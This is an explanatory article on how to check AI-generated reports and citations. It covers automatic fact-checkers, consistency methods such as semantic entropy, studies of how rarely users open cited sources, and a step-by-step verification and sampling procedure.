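| Type of error | Share that GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|
| One or two words of a quotation changed | 95.2% |
| Case misdescribed | 83.2% |
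| Wrong page cited | 52.8% |
| All errors | 84.4% |

The system missed nearly half of the wrong page references, partly because free sources often lack the official page numbers. It also raised many false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right, was 55.0%. If both overall figures cover the same citations, only about 41% of its flags were right, even though a quarter of the citations had errors. Real briefs should have fewer errors, which would lower that share further. Some false alarms may have been real mistakes by the original lawyers, though, because the system found several of those.

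### Smaller and cheaper checkers

Running a large judge model on every sentence is expensive, so developers also train small models that only compare text with evidence. MiniCheck is one of the best known. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) summarises earlier findings that these small checkers match large judges at a fraction of the cost.

Automatic checks can fail badly on unfamiliar material. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) tested a version of MiniCheck on answers containing computer code, half of which had an error. It caught every error, but only half of the answers it flagged had one, the same result as flagging every answer.

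Kovács and colleagues trained a small model to mark the exact words in an answer that the evidence doesn't support. In a sentence about a pumping station, it might mark only the year. They made training examples by having another model introduce a small change into correct answers, such as a different number or an invented section, so they knew which characters were wrong. The table gives F1 scores for finding those characters, where 1 is perfect.

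| Material | Small trained model | gpt-oss-120b, a large general model |
|---|---|---|
| Project documentation | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Research papers | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Output of software tools | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Computer code | 0.60 | 0.18 |

The small model had an advantage because the researchers trained and tested it on the same kind of planted error. On RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked mistakes that models had made themselves, its score fell to 0.57. It was better at detecting whether an answer contained any mistake, scoring 0.82. The engineer could use such a tool to decide which answers to read closely, but the words it leaves unmarked may still be wrong.

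Finding unsupported claims doesn't necessarily lead to a better report. Chaganti had a small model write research summaries, then tried deleting the weak claims, rewriting them or attaching other sources. All three methods raised the share of claims that their sources supported, but they also removed citations to relevant papers. As a result, none beat the unrepaired draft on a measure that counts both support and relevant citations. Giving the model 1,500 characters of each source before it wrote, instead of 400, worked better and raised the supported share from 45% to 58%.

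### Asking the same question several times

Some checks need no source and instead rely on a model's tendency to give different answers when it is guessing, as DeepSeek-V3 did about Kalai's birthday. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes the two best-known methods. One of them, SelfCheckGPT, takes one answer generated at temperature 0 and several more generated at temperature 1. It compares each sentence of the first answer with the other answers and gives a high risk score to any sentence they contradict or don't support.

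The other method, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups. Suppose the engineer asks a model ten times, without giving it a document, when the city's oldest pumping station opened. "It opened in 1962" and "The opening year was 1962" go in the same group because each implies the other. The score is −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group.

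| Answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All ten give 1962 | 0 |
| Nine give 1962, one gives 1971 | 0.33 |
| Four give 1962, three 1971, two 1958 and one 1965 | 1.28 |
| Ten different years | 2.30 |

A developer uses questions with known answers to choose a cut-off, then treats any score above it as a warning.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts this to single claims within a long answer. It generates 25 more answers and groups them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or don't mention it. If all 25 fall into the same group, the entropy is zero, whichever group it is. A detail that the model invented once and never repeated could therefore look as reliable as a claim that all 25 answers support.

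In the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, comparing just two answers removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models, but only a third of those from Claude Opus 4.5.

Semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats. If the model learned from an inaccurate web page that the station opened in 1971, it may give that year all ten times, and the entropy will be zero. The same happens when a model misreads a table in the same way at every attempt. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy as detecting only a subset of hallucinations.

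Repeated errors may also make up a larger share of all errors as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but repeated errors stayed as common or became more common. All four types of detection method it tested struggled with repeated errors. Asking the model again is therefore a good way to find guesses, but getting the same answer does little to confirm it. Asking again also multiplies the computation needed, as *HalluScan* (2026) points out, because the model has to write every answer several times.

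### Asking a model to review the answer

A user can also paste an answer back into a chatbot and ask whether it is right. Xu and colleagues tested this on references. They gave 13 models, with online search switched on, 50 valid and 50 invalid references from their audit of published papers, one at a time. The models judged 38% correctly on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5 scored 36% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 27%. The best model, Baidu's ERNIE, scored 56% by rejecting almost every reference, including 44 of the 50 valid ones.

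Scores so far below 50% suggest that the references were unusually misleading. The invalid ones had got past peer reviewers, and some of the valid ones may have been works that CiteVerifier couldn't find. In Fan and colleagues' test, an OpenAI model with web search agreed with people on 98% of references. The two tests used different references, models and search tools, so the gap doesn't show which of these mattered most. A reviewing model is more useful if it has to link to every reference it accepts, because the user can then open the page. The sample prompt in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) requires these links.

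Models have a poor record of correcting themselves without outside evidence. Chaganti cites several studies, mostly from 2023 and 2024, in which models couldn't reliably fix their own reasoning and small models improved only with a strong external checker. Newer models may do better, but a model reviewing its own answer still relies on the same learned information, including any errors, that it used to write the answer.

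A different model is a better reviewer because the errors one model repeats often differ from those of another, as *Too Consistent to Detect* found. Adding signals from inside a second model substantially improved the detection of repeated errors in all three families of models the paper tested. Chatbot users can't read those internal signals, but they can put the same question to a model from another company without showing it the first answer. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong, and the engineer can check that point in the report. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both models may have learned the same wrong date from the same web page.

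## How people check, and a procedure for doing it

Every automatic check leaves some claims that only a person can settle, by opening and reading the source. Most readers seldom do this, even when the source is one click away.

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary written by a model with links to its sources. People clicked one of those links in about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. The true figure may be slightly higher, because the researchers counted only the first three sources and collected the summaries in April, by which time some may have changed. The figure also includes the many searches that need no checking.

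People open more sources when their task is to judge an answer, but most still open none. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gave 308 people answers to difficult factual questions, half of them wrong. When an answer came with sources, people clicked on at least one 26% of the time, and 189 people never clicked. In a smaller study in the same paper, people who thought aloud as they worked clicked 64% of the time, so being observed may make people more careful. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references had the highest click rate, at about 12%, yet the students' satisfaction with most of the chatbots was above 4 out of 5.

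Users describe themselves as more careful than the low click rates suggest. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US AI users for *When Should I Trust This?*, and most reported verifying answers at least some of the time. That is compatible with the click rates, because someone who checks one answer in twenty could say the same. Some also check by searching elsewhere, which doesn't count as a click on a cited source.

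### How citations affect trust

A citation can make people trust an answer more even if they don't open it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.73 for answers with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so most of the increase came from the first citation.

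Ding and colleagues report that even citations picked at random from other people's questions slightly raised trust in a chatbot's answers. Genuine citations raised it by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13. People looked at a citation's address for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had a citation. When they looked at a random one, their trust averaged 7.55, about the same as for answers with no citation, but they didn't trust the chatbot's later answers any less.

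In a larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI-written search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Adding reference links raised trust, and it made no difference whether the links were valid, broken or invented. The effect varied by topic and was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions when each was taken separately.

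Users' votes show a similar pattern. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes comparing pairs of answers from models with search, and examined the citations in about 800 conversations. Users' preferences were associated almost as strongly with irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) as with supporting ones (0.29). This is only a correlation, and answers that users like for other reasons may have more citations of both kinds.

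Researchers may be harder to impress with citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 choices that 102 researchers made between answers to scientific questions. The researchers were slightly less likely to choose an answer if it had more citations than the alternative, and slightly more likely to choose it if it drew on a wider variety of sources.

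A label stating a chatbot's confidence is no substitute for checking its answer. Warren and colleagues tested such labels, along with source labels, on 5,151 people. The labels slightly changed people's opinion of an answer, but this effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. People also disagreed about what "confidence" meant. One interviewee thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already double-checked its answer.

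Opening the sources seems to help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, when the model's answer was wrong, people who clicked on a source got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The people who clicked may have been more careful, but the researchers also assigned sources at random. Adding sources to a one-line wrong answer cut the share who agreed with it from 78% to 68%, while adding the model's explanation instead raised it to 83%. All the sources were real and most were accurate, so this result may not hold for the invented links that Li and Aral tested.

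### What researchers say they do

Some researchers don't check their references, even though their own names go on the paper. Xu and colleagues surveyed 97 researchers and used 94 of the responses. Of the 86 who answered a question about AI tools, 75 (87.2%) used them in their research. Of those 75, 13 cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Of all 94, 39 copied reference records without checking them.

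Peer reviewers didn't make up for this. Of the 30 reviewers in the survey, 23 did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Yet 31 of the 75 AI users came across hallucinated citations often or very often. 44% of respondents said they would check a suspicious reference privately or ignore it, so the author and editor might never hear about it. These habits help explain why so many fabricated references survive peer review.

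The survey is small. With 30 reviewers, the 76.7% figure has a margin of error of about 15 points, and people who worry about fake references may have been more likely to respond. Xu and colleagues also suspect that respondents overstated their diligence, since 86.7% reported verifying references.

### What careful checking costs

Two postgraduates spent ten hours checking about 120 claims for Fan and colleagues. That is about five minutes per claim if each of them spent ten hours, or half that if ten hours was their combined time. They needed the time because they had to understand each paper before they could judge whether it supported a claim.

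Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested faster methods of checking. They gave 162 people 15 AI answers about three short science articles, with about 30% of them deliberately made wrong. One group could consult the whole article, another saw the three passages that best matched each answer, and a third saw only an explanation written by a language model. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

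| What people could consult | Time per answer | Correct verdicts | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 86% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 83% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 81% | 40% | 2% |

The three groups judged similar shares of the answers correctly, but someone who accepted every answer would have been right 70% of the time. The people with AI explanations accepted nearly every answer and missed more than half of the errors. They also trusted the AI that wrote the answers more than the other groups did. The prompt for the explanations asked the model to justify each answer, so a neutral review might have misled them less.

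Passages were a good compromise for simple facts, such as where a study took place. For lists and summaries, people with the whole article did better than those with AI explanations and somewhat better than those with passages, though the second difference could be due to chance. The articles were short and written for the public, so checking a claim in a 200-page report will usually take longer than 46 seconds.

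### A procedure for a long document

Nobody seems to have tested the following procedure as a whole. Experiments support some of its steps, and the rest are inferences from the errors models make.

1. Confirm that the model can read the whole file. Ask for details that nobody could guess from near the beginning, the middle and the end, including one from a table and one from a chart. Models sometimes describe files they never received, so a general summary proves little. A correct detail shows that the model could reach that page, but a search step may have fetched it alone. If a question depends on the whole report, such as which pumping stations missed an inspection, it is safer to ask about one chapter at a time. This test is an inference from how files go missing.

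2. Include some questions with known answers, and some that the document doesn't answer. For the unanswerable ones, ask about a real pumping station but choose a detail that the report leaves out, because models are better at declining when the whole subject is invented. One such question isn't enough. A model that fabricates answers to a quarter of unanswerable questions has a 25% chance of being caught by one question and a 76% chance of being caught by five (1 − 0.75⁵). Researchers use both kinds of question to compare models, but a handful can only expose a bad model, not prove that a model is good.

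3. Ask for the exact sentence and page behind each claim, then search the document for the sentence. Tell the model that "not in the document" is an acceptable answer. Searching for five or six consecutive words works better than pasting in a long quotation, which a line break in the PDF can interrupt. This step has the best experimental support. Most of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested on medical guidelines quoted accurately when asked to, and Irons and colleagues found that passages helped people catch errors quickly. The quotation has to cover the whole claim, so any part it leaves out needs its own evidence.

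4. Find each outside source through an independent database. Search for the title in a library catalogue, PubMed or the publisher's website, and open the paper from there, because the model's own link may lead to a different paper. Lookups are well tested as a way to find invented references, but Mohammad Hosseini told Retraction Watch that AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete are a bigger problem. It is also worth checking who published a web page. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran a detection program on the pages cited by four AI search engines, and it classed about 16% of them as AI-generated. Such a page may be correct, and the detector may be wrong, but a page written by a model can contain the same kinds of error as the answer that cites it.

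5. Read the text around the passage for qualifiers. These include conditions, definitions, dates and the notes under tables. Then search for other mentions of the same subject, because the exception may be 40 pages away. For a list or a summary, read the whole section. The results for whole articles give this step some indirect support, but nobody has measured how many errors it catches in long reports.

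6. Recompute the figures. Check that each number comes from the right row, column and year, and that the units match, then redo the calculation. Searching for a number alone wouldn't have exposed the World Bank system's mix-up of countries. This step needs no experiment to justify it when the result can be worked out from the report.

7. Start a new conversation after an error. Attach the file again and repeat the question without including the wrong answer. The reason is that some wrong references came back in later answers in Fan and colleagues' test, though they didn't test whether restarting helps. Earlier answers based on the same table or source need another look too.

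Seeing a citation can influence a reader, so it also makes sense to decide which claims to check before reading the answer for its conclusions.

### How many claims to check

At five minutes each, the engineer could check all twenty answers in an hour and 40 minutes. A research agent's report with 300 claims would take 25 hours, so the engineer may prefer to check a random sample.

Suppose 10% of the claims are wrong. The chance that 30 randomly chosen claims are all right is then 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. That is unlikely enough that 30 correct claims are good evidence that the error rate is below about 10%. In general, if *n* claims all prove correct, the highest error rate *p* that is still plausible by the usual 5% standard solves this equation:

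(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For samples of 30 or more, the solution is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Claims checked, all correct | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If a reader checks a sample of 30 claims from a report of 300 and finds them all correct, up to 27 of the other 270 could still plausibly be wrong. The true number may be much lower, or zero, but the reader can't tell from the sample. If one of the 30 is wrong, the highest plausible error rate rises from about 10% to about 15%.

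The calculation only works if the engineer picks the claims at random, for example by numbering them and using a random number generator. People choosing for themselves tend to pick claims that look suspicious or are easy to check. The errors also have to be reasonably independent. If the agent misread one table and took 20 claims from it, a sample could easily miss all 20.

It also assumes that the checker notices every error. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people who had whole articles caught about 74% of the wrong answers. If someone with that success rate finds no errors in 30 claims, the result rules out only error rates above about 13%. For someone who relied on AI explanations and caught 40%, the limit would be about 23%.

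### When to check every claim

The right sample size depends on what an error would cost. If a check takes five minutes and an undetected error would cost an hour of rework, checking saves time on average when more than one claim in 12 is wrong (5/60, or 8.3%). To show that the error rate is below that, the engineer needs about 36 correct claims in a row. The general formula is:

claims to check = 3 × cost of an error / cost of a check

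| Cost of an undetected error | Error rate at which checking pays | Correct claims needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 17% | 18 |
| 1 hour | 8.3% | 36 |
| 5 hours | 1.7% | 180 |
| 10 hours | 0.8% | 360 |

The sample size in the last row is larger than the 300 claims in the report, so the engineer should check all of them. The same applies to any report of that length if the harm from an error would outweigh the effort of a check by more than about 100 to 1. If the engineer finds an error in a sample, they can no longer assume that the remaining claims are good enough, and should check all of them, or at least every claim of the same kind.

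The formula gives all errors equal weight, but they are rarely equally serious. The height of a flood wall matters more than the year a committee first met. The engineer can therefore sort the claims before sampling, check every one that affects the design, and sample only the background claims. Sampling can't show that a report has no errors, so it is unsuitable wherever a single error would be unacceptable, as with a drug dose, a case cited in court or the load a flood gate must withstand.
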